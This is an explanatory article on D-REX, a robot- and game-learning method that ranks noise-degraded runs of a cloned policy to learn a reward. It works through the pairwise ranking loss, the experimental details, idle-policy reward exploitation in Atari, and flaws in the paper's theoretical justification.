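# Ranking demonstrations automatically by adding noise to a cloned policy

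## What problem do automatic rankings solve?

Automatic ranking of demonstrations is a technique for training robots and game-playing programs on examples of a task, including badly performed ones. Suppose a person steers a small robot across a room to its charging dock, scraping a table leg and overshooting a turn on the way. A program trains a copy of the person's driving from the recording. It then runs the copy twice with added noise, replacing a fifth of its choices with random commands in the first run and half of them in the second. The first run will probably be rougher than the person's, and the second may never reach the dock. This gives a plausible ranking without anyone having to judge the runs, with the person's run first, the less noisy run second and the noisier run last. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum,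 2019) introduced D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), an algorithm that infers the goal of a task from such a ranking. D-REX depends on the ranking assumption, which is that more noise makes performance worse.

### Terms

A state is the situation at one moment, for instance the robot's position and speed or the picture on a game screen, and an action is what the robot or program does next. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the sum of these numbers along a trajectory is its return. In symbols, the return of a trajectory τ is

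J(τ | R*) = Σ γᵗ R*(sₜ),

where R* is the task's real reward function, sₜ is the state at step t, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner never sees R*. Researchers use the return under R*, the true return, only afterwards, to check how well the learner has done.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It tries out a policy, adds up the rewards, and changes the policy so that actions leading to high total reward become more likely. This requires a reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings. A learner can instead use demonstrations, either by copying them directly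 or by inferring a reward function from them and then running reinforcement learning on it.

### Why imitation stops near the demonstrator's level

Behavioral cloning is a direct way to learn from demonstrations. It treats each recorded pair of state and action as a training example and fits a policy, usually a neural network, that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. The fitted policy is called the cloned policy. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, defines behavioral cloning equivalently as minimizing the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions.

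This objective does not distinguish good actions from mistakes, so the copy reproduces both. According to Brown and colleagues, a cloned policy usually does only about as well as the demonstrator does on average, unless the demonstrator's mistakes are roughly random. If a person turns correctly at a corner seven times out of ten and errs in a different direction each of the other three times, a copy that takes the most probable action will turn correctly every time. But if the person always overshoots the corner, the copy will learn to overshoot it too. On the nine simulated tasks used to test cloning in the D-REX paper, the copy scored below the demonstrator's average on six and above it on three.

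Cloned policies also make errors that have little to do with the quality of the demonstrations. Small errors carry a policy into unfamiliar states, where it makes larger ones. This mismatch between the states in training and the states in use is called covariate shift. ALVINN, a self-driving project of the late 1980s, trained a neural network to map images of the road to a human driver's steering angle. According to *DART*, a 2017 Robohub article by Laskey, Lee and Goldberg, the driver had always kept to the center of the road, so the data contained no examples of steering back from the edge. Once the trained car began to drift, it did not recover.

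Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations indirectly, by recovering a reward function from them. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) notes that even with an optimal demonstrator, a large class of reward functions fits the same behavior, including all constant ones. Most methods narrow the choice by looking for a reward under which the demonstrator appears close to optimal, which goes wrong when the demonstrator is clumsy. If the person scrapes the table leg on every run, a reward that makes those runs look optimal has to treat scraping as harmless or even useful, and reinforcement learning on that reward produces a robot that scrapes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a related fault in methods that maximize the likelihood of the data, which tend to assign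 high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, whether or not it is optimal.

### What a ranking adds

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) proposed looking for a reward that explains a ranking of the demonstrations, whereas earlier methods had looked for one that justifies the demonstrations themselves. If a robot scrapes the furniture once, four times and nine times in three runs, ranked from best to worst, a reward that subtracts a point per scrape reproduces the ranking. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behavior optimal, but it gives the three runs equal returns, so a single ranked pair rules it out. The poor runs are useful because they contain what the robot should avoid, often in parts of the room that a competent driver never enters.

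The penalty per scrape also applies outside the range of the data. A run without scrapes earns more reward than the best demonstration, even though the recordings contain no such run, and reinforcement learning can search for one. Whether the learner outperforms the demonstrator depends on how much room for improvement the demonstrator left and how accurate the learned reward is, according to a theorem in the D-REX paper.

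T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), a method from 2019, learns from demonstrations that somebody has already ordered from worst to best. It trains a neural network to give the better trajectory in each pair the higher return, then runs reinforcement learning on the learned reward. With 12 ranked demonstrations per game, it beat the best demonstration on seven of eight Atari games.

*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) describes T-REX, D-REX and a successor, SSRR (Self-Supervised Reward Regression), as methods for uncovering near-optimal behavior already present in imperfect data. That description is too narrow for at least T-REX, which can learn a policy much better than any of its demonstrations. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the best demonstration in the weakest set covered a distance of 12.5, and the policy T-REX learned from that set covered 46.9.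 The paper correctly notes that these methods assume the demonstrator and learner can perform the same actions. This assumption fails when a skilled person has to use a control interface that blocks the efficient movements.

A ranking narrows the choice of reward but doesn't determine it, because anything that happens to increase with rank can be mistaken for the goal. In Pong, for example, T-REX learned a reward that favored long games with no clear win or loss. Kim and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of demonstrations, a ranking-based estimate of the reward stays wrong by a fixed amount even when the data would let their own method get arbitrarily close to the true reward.

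### The pairwise ranking loss

To train a reward function on a ranking, T-REX uses a formula that goes by two names, the Bradley–Terry model and the Luce–Shepard choice rule. Let R(A) and R(B) be the returns of two trajectories under the learned reward. The model's probability that B is the better one is

P(B better than A) = exp R(B) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

If the ranking does place B above A, the loss for this pair is −log P, and training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all pairs. For learned returns of 3 for the better trajectory and 1 for the worse, exp 3 is about 20.09 and exp 1 about 2.72. The probability is then 20.09 / 22.80, or 0.881, and the loss is 0.127. Other values show how the loss behaves:

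| Return of the better trajectory | Return of the worse trajectory | Probability of the correct order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.119 | 2.127 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

The loss for getting the order wrong is almost seventeen times the loss for getting it right by the same margin. The loss depends only on the difference between the returns, so 103 and 101 would give the same loss as 3 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. The last row of the table shows a weakness. Doubling every reward lowers the loss without changing the order, so the size of a learned return means little by itself. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale their learned rewards to a fixed mean and spread before using them.

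Twelve demonstrations give a neural network few training examples, so T-REX cuts the trajectories into short consecutive pieces, called snippets, and compares those. For most of the Atari games, it drew 6,000 pairs of snippets, with each snippet 50 to 100 observations long. Each snippet gets the rank of its trajectory. Some of these ranks are wrong, because a poor run can contain a good stretch, and the method relies on the errors averaging out.

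### What rankings cost, and when nobody can give them

People can supply the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare several hundred to several thousand pairs of one- to two-second clips per task. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, and the experiments needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. T-REX needs fewer comparisons, since 12 demonstrations form only 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. Robotics researchers still collect hundreds of such labels. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people each made 50 comparisons for each of two simulated tasks, pressing a button and opening a door. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, gathered 295 comparisons for one task, in which a robot moves toast to a plate with a spatula.

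Spending an afternoon on labeling is practical for one task, but less so for hundreds. The accuracy of the labels is a more serious problem. Brown and colleagues tested T-REX with rankings from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They collected six labels for each pair of game recordings, took the majority answer, and discarded ties and pairs on which most workers were unsure. The remaining labels matched the true order 88.1% of the time on Breakout but only 58.6% of the time on the racing game Enduro, where random guessing would give 50%. With these labels, T-REX still beat the best demonstration on five of the eight games. On Enduro it scored almost nothing, compared with 587 points with correct rankings. The researchers consider these labels a worst case, because the workers had not played the games and some may have clicked at random.

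Careful raters also struggle when the question has no clear answer. In the toast task, one run might move the bread with the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula properly but drops the toast. Torne and colleagues found that asking which run is "better overall" in such cases gives noisy labels. They instead ask for separate judgments on qualities such as speed or care, which improves the labels but still requires a human rater.

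In other situations, no ranking is available. A robot's training data may consist of old recordings whose makers are no longer available or, in an example from the *D-REX Project Page*, videos downloaded from YouTube with no information on who performed well. The demonstrations may all be of similar quality, which makes them hard for a rater to order. Demonstrators may be equally good at different tasks, a case that Kim and colleagues say ranking methods cannot handle. A single demonstration has nothing to be ranked against. D-REX addresses the shortage of both labels and variety because it generates its own worse runs and can rank them by the amount of noise added to each. It does not help when demonstrators have different strengths.

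### Earlier uses of noise

Inverse reinforcement learning methods used random behavior well before 2019. Boularias and colleagues wanted to learn a reward without a model of how the environment responds to actions. Their reward was a weighted sum of known features, such as crossing the finish line or leaving the track in a simulated car race. They adjusted each weight by comparing how much of its feature appeared in the expert's runs with how much appeared in a reweighted sample of other trajectories, which they generated with a policy that picked actions uniformly at random. On a 50-by-50 grid, ten random trajectories were enough to learn a reward similar to the expert's. In *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013) applied a related method to robot arms, using slightly perturbed trajectories instead of fully random ones.

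Brown and colleagues count both methods as special cases of D-REX with a single noise level and a reward that is linear in features chosen beforehand. This fits the methods' data better than their purpose, since Boularias and colleagues needed random trajectories to estimate a quantity they could not compute and did not treat them as bad examples to be ranked. But with one noise level, there are only two grades of behavior, demonstrated and noisy, and no way to tell which of two noisy runs is worse.

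Like D-REX, DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) adds noise, but it does so to address the drift that troubled ALVINN. In *DART*, the research paper behind the Robohub article, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) add small random disturbances to the demonstrator's commands during the demonstration. The demonstrator has to correct for them, so the recordings include examples of recovery. The algorithm tunes the noise to match the errors that the trained robot is likely to make. When four people taught a robot to reach for an object in a cluttered space, this raised performance by 62% on average over ordinary behavioral cloning. DART needs a demonstrator who is present and able to correct for the noise, and the robot learns to copy the corrections. D-REX adds noise to the cloned policy after the demonstrator has finished, raises it until the policy acts entirely at random, and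 uses the resulting runs as examples of doing the task badly.

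## How does D-REX rank demonstrations without human labels?

D-REX takes three inputs: a set of demonstrations, a noise schedule (the list of noise levels to use) and the number of runs to make at each level. Brown and colleagues then go through five steps:

1. Train a cloned policy on the demonstrations.
2. At each noise level ε, run the cloned policy several times, replacing each action with a random one with probability ε.
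3. Pair up runs from different noise levels and label the less noisy run in each pair as the better one.
4. Train a reward function on the labeled pairs, using T-REX.
5. Train a policy on that reward function with reinforcement learning.

Step 3 replaces the human rater with a rule that prefers the run with less noise, without checking what happened in either run. If a robot reaches its dock at ε = 0.5 and gets stuck under the table at ε = 0.2, the label still favors the stuck run. Such labels can be right only on average, so the method relies on T-REX to tolerate some errors. In tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Brown and colleagues had randomly swapped neighbors in a correct ranking and found T-REX fairly robust until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order.

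According to the *D-REX Project Page*, D-REX could use a different imitation method to train the policy, a different kind of disturbance to degrade it, and a different preference-based method to learn the reward. The original experiments used behavioral cloning, random actions and T-REX for these steps, followed by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

Steps 2 and 5 both require running a policy, so D-REX needs a simulator or a robot that can safely act at random. The reward function stays fixed throughout step 5. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a rival method for demonstrators of mixed skill, criticizes this because the policy may reach states that the demonstrations never covered. The noisy runs cover extra states, but mostly those that bad behavior leads to. A policy that outperforms the demonstrator may visit states that appear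 in neither the demonstrations nor the noisy runs, and the learned reward for those states is a guess.

### How the noise enters

The program decides afresh at every step whether to replace the cloned action. What it replaces the action with depends on the task.

For robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, an action is a list of numbers between −1 and 1 that drive the joints. At each step, the robot takes the cloned action with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise, it takes a random action, with each number drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The random action completely replaces the cloned one, so a robot in mid-stride may suddenly push a joint the wrong way. A random action has almost no chance of matching the cloned one exactly, so the noise changes a share ε of the steps, or about 200 steps in a 1,000-step run at ε = 0.2.

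In an Atari game, the player chooses from a short list of joystick and button commands. Here D-REX uses a rule called ε-greedy. If |A| is the number of available actions, the probability of choosing action a in state s is

P(a | s) = 1 − ε + ε/|A| if a is the cloned action, and ε/|A| if it is any other action.

The cloned action gets the extra ε/|A| because the random draw can also select it. In a game with six actions and ε = 0.5, the cloned action has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5/6, or 0.583, and each of the other five has 0.083. The noise changes about 42% of the actions rather than 50%. With 18 actions it would change about 47%, so the same ε disturbs the policy slightly less in a game with fewer actions.

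Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, the paper that introduced SSRR, write the noisy policy as a single mixture:

π_ε(a | s) = ε U(a) + (1 − ε) π_BC(a | s),

where π_BC is the cloned policy and U is the random policy. At ε = 0 this is the cloned policy, and at ε = 1 it is the random one.

### Noise schedules and pair counts

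Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on two MuJoCo robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and seven Atari games. The demonstrator was a PPO agent trained on the true reward. They stopped its training early, at a point where it performed much better than random but much worse than a fully trained agent. This guaranteed that the demonstrator was better than random, which D-REX requires because noise can only degrade a policy that is better than random. With real demonstrations, the user has to judge whether this condition holds.

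Each robot task started from one demonstration of 1,000 steps and used 20 noise levels, from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, with five runs at each level. Each Atari game started from ten demonstrations and used five noise levels (0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0), with 20 runs at each. The lowest Atari level is above zero because a cloned policy without noise can get stuck in a game. One passage in the paper's appendix gives this level as 0.01, which is probably left over from the paper's first version, *Ranking-Based Reward Extrapolation without Rankings* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), where 0.01 was used throughout.

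Both schedules produce 100 trajectories, which form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. D-REX treats trajectories from the same noise level as equally good, so it doesn't label those pairs. On the robot tasks, each of the 20 levels has 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 unlabeled pairs, or 200 in total, which leaves 4,750 labeled pairs. On Atari, the five levels form ten pairs of levels, each with 20 × 20 = 400 trajectory pairs, for 4,000 labeled pairs.

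For the robots, Brown and colleagues also discarded every pair of runs whose noise levels were less than 0.3 apart, because labels for nearby levels are often wrong. The levels are spaced 0.05 apart, so the two runs must come from levels at least six steps apart. There are 14 + 13 + … + 1 = 105 such combinations of levels, each with 5 × 5 = 25 pairs, so 2,625 pairs remain and about 45% of the labels are removed. The rule also gives more weight to the ends of the schedule, because runs at ε = 0 are compared with runs from 14 other levels, but runs at ε = 0.5 with runs from only nine.

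The Atari experiments did not use such a rule. Their neighboring noise levels were already 0.23 or 0.25 apart, and a threshold of 0.3 would have eliminated four of the ten pairs of levels.

D-REX can produce thousands of labels from a single demonstration, while a person who ranks 12 demonstrations provides 66 pairs. But D-REX's labels overlap heavily because they all come from 100 runs of one cloned policy, and none of them compares two different ways of doing the task well.

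### What the reward function picks up

The reward function has to fit the labels using whatever differs between cleaner and noisier runs. Brown and colleagues describe this in terms of features, which are measurable properties of a state. A feature that becomes more common with noise is probably bad for the task, and one that is more common in clean runs is probably good. If a feature is equally common at every noise level, it probably doesn't matter and can be left out of the reward function.

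The pairwise loss produces this behavior. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features. For one pair of runs, let Δₖ be the amount of feature k in the better run minus the amount in the worse run, and let P be the probability the model currently assigns to the correct order. The slope of the loss −log P with respect to the weight wₖ is −(1 − P)Δₖ, so training changes wₖ in proportion to (1 − P)Δₖ.

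Take the robot that drives to its dock, and suppose that all weights start at zero, so that P = 0.5. The last column shows the weights after one training step with a step size of 0.1:

| Feature | Run at ε = 0.25 | Run at ε = 0.5 | Difference (Δ) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapes against furniture | 4 | 9 | −5 | −0.25 |
| Meters gained toward the dock | 4 | 1 | +3 | +0.15 |
| Minutes with the ceiling light on | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

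The learned returns are now −0.4 for the cleaner run and −2.1 for the noisier one, which raises P from 0.5 to 0.85. Scrapes lower the return, progress raises it, and the light has no effect. A neural network has to learn its own features from joint positions or pixels, but its final layer is a weighted sum of those features, so the same arithmetic applies to that layer.

This reasoning works only to the extent that adding noise resembles a loss of skill. Random actions make a robot's movements jerky, so D-REX will tend to penalize jerkiness even if only speed matters. Habitual mistakes are a worse problem because D-REX may learn to reward them. Suppose the person scrapes the same table leg on every run and the cloned policy copies this. If a robot driving at random seldom reaches the table, scrapes become rarer as noise increases, and the learned reward function may favor them. Brown and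 colleagues therefore say only that such features are "likely" related to the true reward.

### Turning trajectories into training examples

Much of what makes the method work in practice is in the appendix to the D-REX paper, and the two sets of experiments differ considerably:

| Setting | MuJoCo robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs of snippets | 3 sets of 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Snippet length | Up to 50 steps | 50 to 200 frames |
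| Minimum noise gap of 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Better snippet may not start earlier | No | Yes |
| Hidden parts of the screen | None | Score, lives and other counters |
| Reward networks | 3, averaged | 1 |
| Reward rescaling | Running mean and standard deviation | Sigmoid |
| Do-nothing trajectories | None | 4 per game |

As in T-REX, each snippet inherits the label of its run. This makes some labels wrong but gives the network many more training examples, about ten snippet pairs for every pair of Atari trajectories.

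For Atari, Brown and colleagues set aside 20% of the snippet pairs and stopped training when the error on those pairs had not improved for six consecutive checks. The labels for these pairs also come from the noise levels, so measuring the error requires neither a person nor the true reward. However, this test is lenient because the held-out snippets come from the same 100 runs as the training snippets. A low error shows that the network can recognize noise in those runs, but not necessarily good play.

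When D-REX pairs snippets from two runs, the snippet from the less noisy run may not start earlier than the one from the noisier run. If the noisier snippet begins at frame 400, its partner must begin at frame 400 or later. Without this rule, some labels would be misleading. In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Late in a clumsy game some bricks are gone, while at the start of a skillful game the wall is intact. Labeling the skillful snippet as better would imply that an intact wall is better.

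Brown and colleagues introduced the rule for T-REX, where it gave better results than pairing snippets at random. They suggested that it also works because it encourages rewards that rise as the player makes progress. The better snippet now tends to come from later in the game, so anything that changes over time becomes associated with good play, whether or not noise affects it. That helps in a game like Breakout, where the wall shrinks as the player succeeds. But in a task without lasting progress, such as balancing a pole, it would add a spurious preference for whatever comes late.

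Atari games display the score on screen, so a network could learn to read the score instead of evaluating the gameplay. Brown and colleagues blank out the score and the number of remaining lives, along with counters specific to each game. In the racing game Enduro, they hide the part of the dashboard that shows the car's position in the race. In the submarine game Seaquest, they hide the oxygen meter and the number of divers found. Someone has to know where these displays are, but hiding them makes the learner's task harder because it removes the most direct evidence of the true reward.

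For the robots, Brown and colleagues trained three reward networks, each on a separately drawn set of 5,000 pairs. They rescaled each network's rewards using a running mean and standard deviation, then averaged the three. Without the rescaling, the network with the largest outputs would dominate the average. If only one network greatly overrates a certain posture, averaging cuts the error to a third, so a policy gains less reward by exploiting it.

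For Atari, D-REX keeps rewards at a manageable size by passing a single network's output x through the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Outputs of −2, 0 and 2 become 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88. The function also makes every reward positive. Even a state with a low output gives the agent some reward, so it is always better for the agent to keep playing than to let the game end.

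Staying alive is a good strategy in many Atari games, so the sigmoid, which rewards survival, could have been responsible for D-REX's results. Brown and colleagues tested this by training an agent with a reward of 1 for every time step. On Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, this agent beat the best demonstration without learning anything from the demonstrations. On Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can survive indefinitely by doing nothing, it scored 0 and 1. D-REX did better than the constant reward on every game except Pong. The learned reward therefore did more than reward survival, but on some games survival alone explains a good part of the improvement over the demonstrator.

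### The do-nothing trajectories

On Atari, noisy runs alone were not sufficient examples of bad play. The learned reward often gave the agent a small positive amount for being alive, and during reinforcement learning the agent sometimes learned to collect it by sitting at the start screen and never beginning the game. To prevent this, Brown and colleagues recorded four 500-step trajectories per game in which the player does nothing, and ranked them below all other runs, including those with completely random actions.

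Random play is a poor substitute for examples of long idle stretches. An agent that picks each of six commands with equal probability will occasionally do nothing for a step or two, but the chance of ten idle steps in a row is about one in 60 million. The reward network is therefore trained on little evidence about long idle stretches, and an agent can keep waiting to accumulate whatever small reward the network assigns to idling.

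Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, measured the effect with a method called Bayesian REX. Where T-REX and D-REX produce one reward function, Bayesian REX samples a large number that fit the same ranking, which shows how much the ranking leaves open. For the shooting game Beam Rider, they saved a PPO agent at four stages of its training and compared these versions with a policy that never acts:

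| Beam Rider policy | True score | Length in steps | Average learned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest version | 481 | 1,373 | 17.1 |
| Second weakest | 703 | 1,413 | 22.7 |
| Second best | 1,829 | 2,390 | 45.5 |
| Best version | 2,587 | 2,965 | 57.6 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 |

The learned rewards rank the four versions correctly but place the idle policy above all of them. The idle policy earns only about 0.001 per step, against 0.019 for the best version, but its total is higher because its game lasts until the emulator times out, more than 30 times as long. Its return also varies widely across the sampled reward functions, and 5% of them give it a return of −1,557 or lower, so the ranking did not determine whether idling is good or bad.

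These experiments used correctly ranked demonstrations and no noise. The problem therefore comes from learning a reward from a ranking that contains only active play, so better automatic labels would not fix it.

Adding a ranked example of idling can help correct a learned reward that favors idling. On Breakout, a policy that never releases the ball had an average learned return of 41.2, compared with 13.9 for the best of four partly trained agents. The researchers then added an idle run to the bottom of the ranking and a run by a much stronger policy to the top. The idle policy's average learned return fell to −5.0, and the best partly trained agent's rose to 26.3. Because the researchers added both runs at once, the experiment does not show how much of the correction came from the idle run.

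### How much task knowledge goes in

Ranking idleness last is a human judgment about the task, even though nobody has to watch a run to make it. Brown and colleagues admit that this "does encode some amount of domain knowledge into the reward function". They argue that doing nothing is usually worse than attempting the task, but acknowledge that inaction may be best in extremely risky situations, and leave such tasks to future work. A robot holding a full glass over a laptop, for example, should perhaps stay still until it is sure of its next movement, but a reward function trained this way would push it to act.

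The judgment takes little effort to make, but if each of the four idle trajectories is paired with all 100 noisy runs, it adds 400 training pairs to the 4,000 that the noise levels provide. Brown and colleagues give no scores for D-REX without these pairs, so we can't tell how many of the Atari results depend on them.

The start-time rule and the sigmoid both favor rewards that suit Atari, although the paper does not describe them as task knowledge. The rule assumes that a game advances as time passes, and the sigmoid makes survival valuable. Both are reasonable for most of the seven games, and a designer who knows the games would choose them for that reason. Someone applying D-REX to an unfamiliar task would have to decide, without access to the true reward, whether they still make sense.

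The robot experiments used none of these aids. Subtracting the running mean gives an average step a reward of about zero, so longer runs don't automatically earn more. The 0.3 gap and the three networks reflect only how noisy the labels are. Hopper and HalfCheetah therefore better test whether noise levels can replace human labels, although they are only two tasks and both involve moving forward. The learned policy outperformed the demonstration it started from on both tasks.

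## Why should more noise mean worse behavior?

D-REX ranks runs with more noise lower, which makes sense only if noise tends to make behavior worse. Brown and colleagues say they prove that, with high probability, the noisy policy's expected return rises as the noise level falls. In an appendix, they first work out how often a noisy policy makes mistakes, then use an older theorem to relate mistakes to performance. The first step holds only under a condition that the paper never states, and the older theorem is too weak to show that returns rise as noise falls.

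### How often a noisy clone makes a mistake

The argument assumes a finite list of actions, exactly one of which is best in each state. Any other choice counts as a mistake. Let |A| be the number of actions and β the probability that the cloned policy picks the best one.

At each step, the cloned policy stays in control with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake with probability 1 − β. Otherwise a random action takes over, which is a mistake with probability (|A| − 1)/|A|. The overall mistake rate is therefore

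q(ε) = (1 − β)(1 − ε) + ε(|A| − 1)/|A|.

This is a straight line in ε. Going from no noise to full noise removes the clone's mistakes, 1 − β, and brings in those of random choice, 1 − 1/|A|. The slope is the difference:

(1 − 1/|A|) − (1 − β) = β − 1/|A|.

A random guess picks the best action with probability 1/|A|. Adding noise therefore makes mistakes more frequent only if the clone picks the best action more often than that. If the clone picks it less often, noise makes mistakes rarer.

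Brown and colleagues do not derive this slope. They assume that |A| is large, replace (|A| − 1)/|A| with 1, and continue with the simpler formula q ≈ 1 − β(1 − ε). Its slope is β, which cannot be negative, so in this version noise never reduces mistakes, however bad the clone is. Two examples show the difference:

| Noise level | 18 actions, β = 0.6, exact | 18 actions, β = 0.6, simplified | 4 actions, β = 0.2, exact | 4 actions, β = 0.2, simplified |
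|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.775 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The simplification introduces little error when there are 18 actions. With four actions and a poor clone, however, the true mistake rate falls from 0.80 to 0.75 as noise increases, while the simplified rate rises to 1. Demonstrations from someone who always reacts too late could produce such a clone, because a command that was right a moment ago is often wrong now.

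The argument does not apply to the robot tasks. Hopper and HalfCheetah have continuous actions, so neither a clone nor a random draw has any real chance of choosing exactly the best combination of joint commands. The number of mistakes would be the same at every noise level, so it would give no reason to expect the noisier runs to be worse.

### From a rate to a count

If mistakes at different steps are independent, the number of mistakes X in a run of T steps follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in T tosses of a biased coin. Its mean is Tq and its standard deviation is √(Tq(1 − q)). The clone with 18 actions and β = 0.6 averages 400 mistakes in 1,000 steps without noise and 672 at ε = 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 15 in both cases.

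Brown and colleagues then appeal to Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. For mistakes, which count as 0 or 1 at each step, the version proved by Goel (2025), in *Concentration II*, a set of university lecture notes, becomes

P(|X/T − q| ≥ u) ≤ 2 exp(−2Tu²).

For T = 1,000 and u = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2e⁻⁵, or 0.013, so at most 1.3% of runs will have a count that is 50 or more away from the mean. For a snippet of 50 steps, the same calculation gives 1.56, which is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1.

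The counts are also more likely to put two runs in the right order when their noise levels are further apart. For the same clone, raising ε from 0 to 0.05 adds only 27 mistakes per 1,000 steps, and the noisier run still has fewer mistakes in about one pair in ten. A gap of 0.3 adds 163 mistakes, and reversals almost never happen. In 50-step snippets, though, that gap adds only eight mistakes, and the noisier snippet has fewer mistakes about 4% of the time.

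All of these figures assume that mistakes at different steps are independent, which is doubtful for a robot. Suppose a policy stays on course in half of its runs, with a mistake rate of 0.2, and gets lost early in the other half, with a rate of 0.8. The average is 500 mistakes per 1,000 steps, but the counts cluster around 200 and 800, and hardly any run comes near 500. If the steps were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would put the chance of a run being 100 or more mistakes away from the mean at no more than about four in a billion.

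### The bound on compounding errors

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that counting independent mistakes ignores that one mistake leads to others. To account for this, they use a result from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), which showed that the loss from imitation can grow with the square of a task's length.

The theorem is about cost, so lower numbers are better. In the version given by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, each step costs between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the expected total cost of policy π over T steps. If π departs from the expert's action with probability q in the states that the expert visits, then

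J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²q,

where π* is the expert's policy. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short explanation of the square. The first mistake happens at step t with probability q(1 − q)ᵗ⁻¹. In the worst case the policy never finds its way back and pays the full cost for each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying the two gives at most qT for each possible t, and there are T of them, so the total is at most T²q. With 100 steps and one mistake per thousand, the bound is 10. The exact sum is about 4.9, while a policy that recovered at once from every mistake would lose only about 0.1.

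Brown and colleagues insert their simplified mistake rate and obtain

J(π_BC(· | ε)) ≤ J(π*) + T²(1 − β(1 − ε)).

Here J must mean cost, although it stands for return elsewhere in their paper. If J were return, the inequality would be trivially true, because no policy can earn more than the optimal one.

They conclude that the gap between the noisy clone and the expert grows as ε goes from 0 to 1, but they show only that the upper limit on the gap grows. If the limits at three increasing noise levels are 100, 200 and 300, actual gaps of 90, 60 and 40 satisfy all three, even though performance improves with noise. To prove the ordering, they would need a lower limit on the noisier policy's gap that exceeds the upper limit on the cleaner policy's gap. The appendix contains no such lower limit. Ross and colleagues describe problems where the gap does grow with the square of T, but these are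 worst cases, and a robot crossing a room to its dock need not be one.

The limit is also far too high to be informative at the noise levels D-REX uses. The loss over T steps cannot exceed T, so Rajaraman and colleagues write the bound as the smaller of T and T²q. The squared term matters only when q is below 1/T, which in a 1,000-step run means less than one mistake per thousand steps. For the clone with β = 0.6, T²q is 400,000 without noise and 1,000,000 at full noise, although the largest possible loss is 1,000. Even for a perfect clone, at ε = 0.02, the lowest level in the Atari experiments, the squared term stops mattering once a run is longer than about 50 steps. Over nearly the whole noise schedule, the usable limit is therefore T, which does not rise with the noise.

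### What the argument leaves out

Brown and colleagues say they treat β as constant for simplicity. In practice, a clone is better in some states than in others, and noise changes which states it visits. For example, a robot with four commands might pick the best one 90% of the time on open floor but only 30% of the time beside a table, where it tends to get stuck. Both figures are better than the 25% it would get by guessing randomly. Without noise, the robot spends 80% of its time beside the table, and its overall mistake rate is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.58. At ε = 0.5, the random commands free it more often, and it spends only 20% of its time there. Its mistake rate rises to 0.425 on open floor and 0.725 beside the table, but its overall rate falls to 0.485 because it spends less time where it makes the most mistakes.

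*Imitating the Imperfect* models skill in more detail. It gives each demonstrator an overall expertise level, much like β, but also estimates, for each state and action, the probability that the action came from an optimal policy. It can therefore represent a driver who is good on open floor and poor near furniture.

Counting mistakes also treats them all as equally bad. Suppose a clone with four actions always picks the second-best one, which loses 0.1 reward per step, while the best action loses nothing and the other two lose 1 each. Its β is 0, so making its actions fully random reduces its mistake rate from 100% to 75%. Yet the average reward lost per step rises from 0.1 to (0 + 0.1 + 1 + 1)/4, or about 0.53. The ranking assumption is correct here even though the condition on β fails. The condition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for noise to lower the return, and even a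 user who knew β would not know whether the ranking is right.

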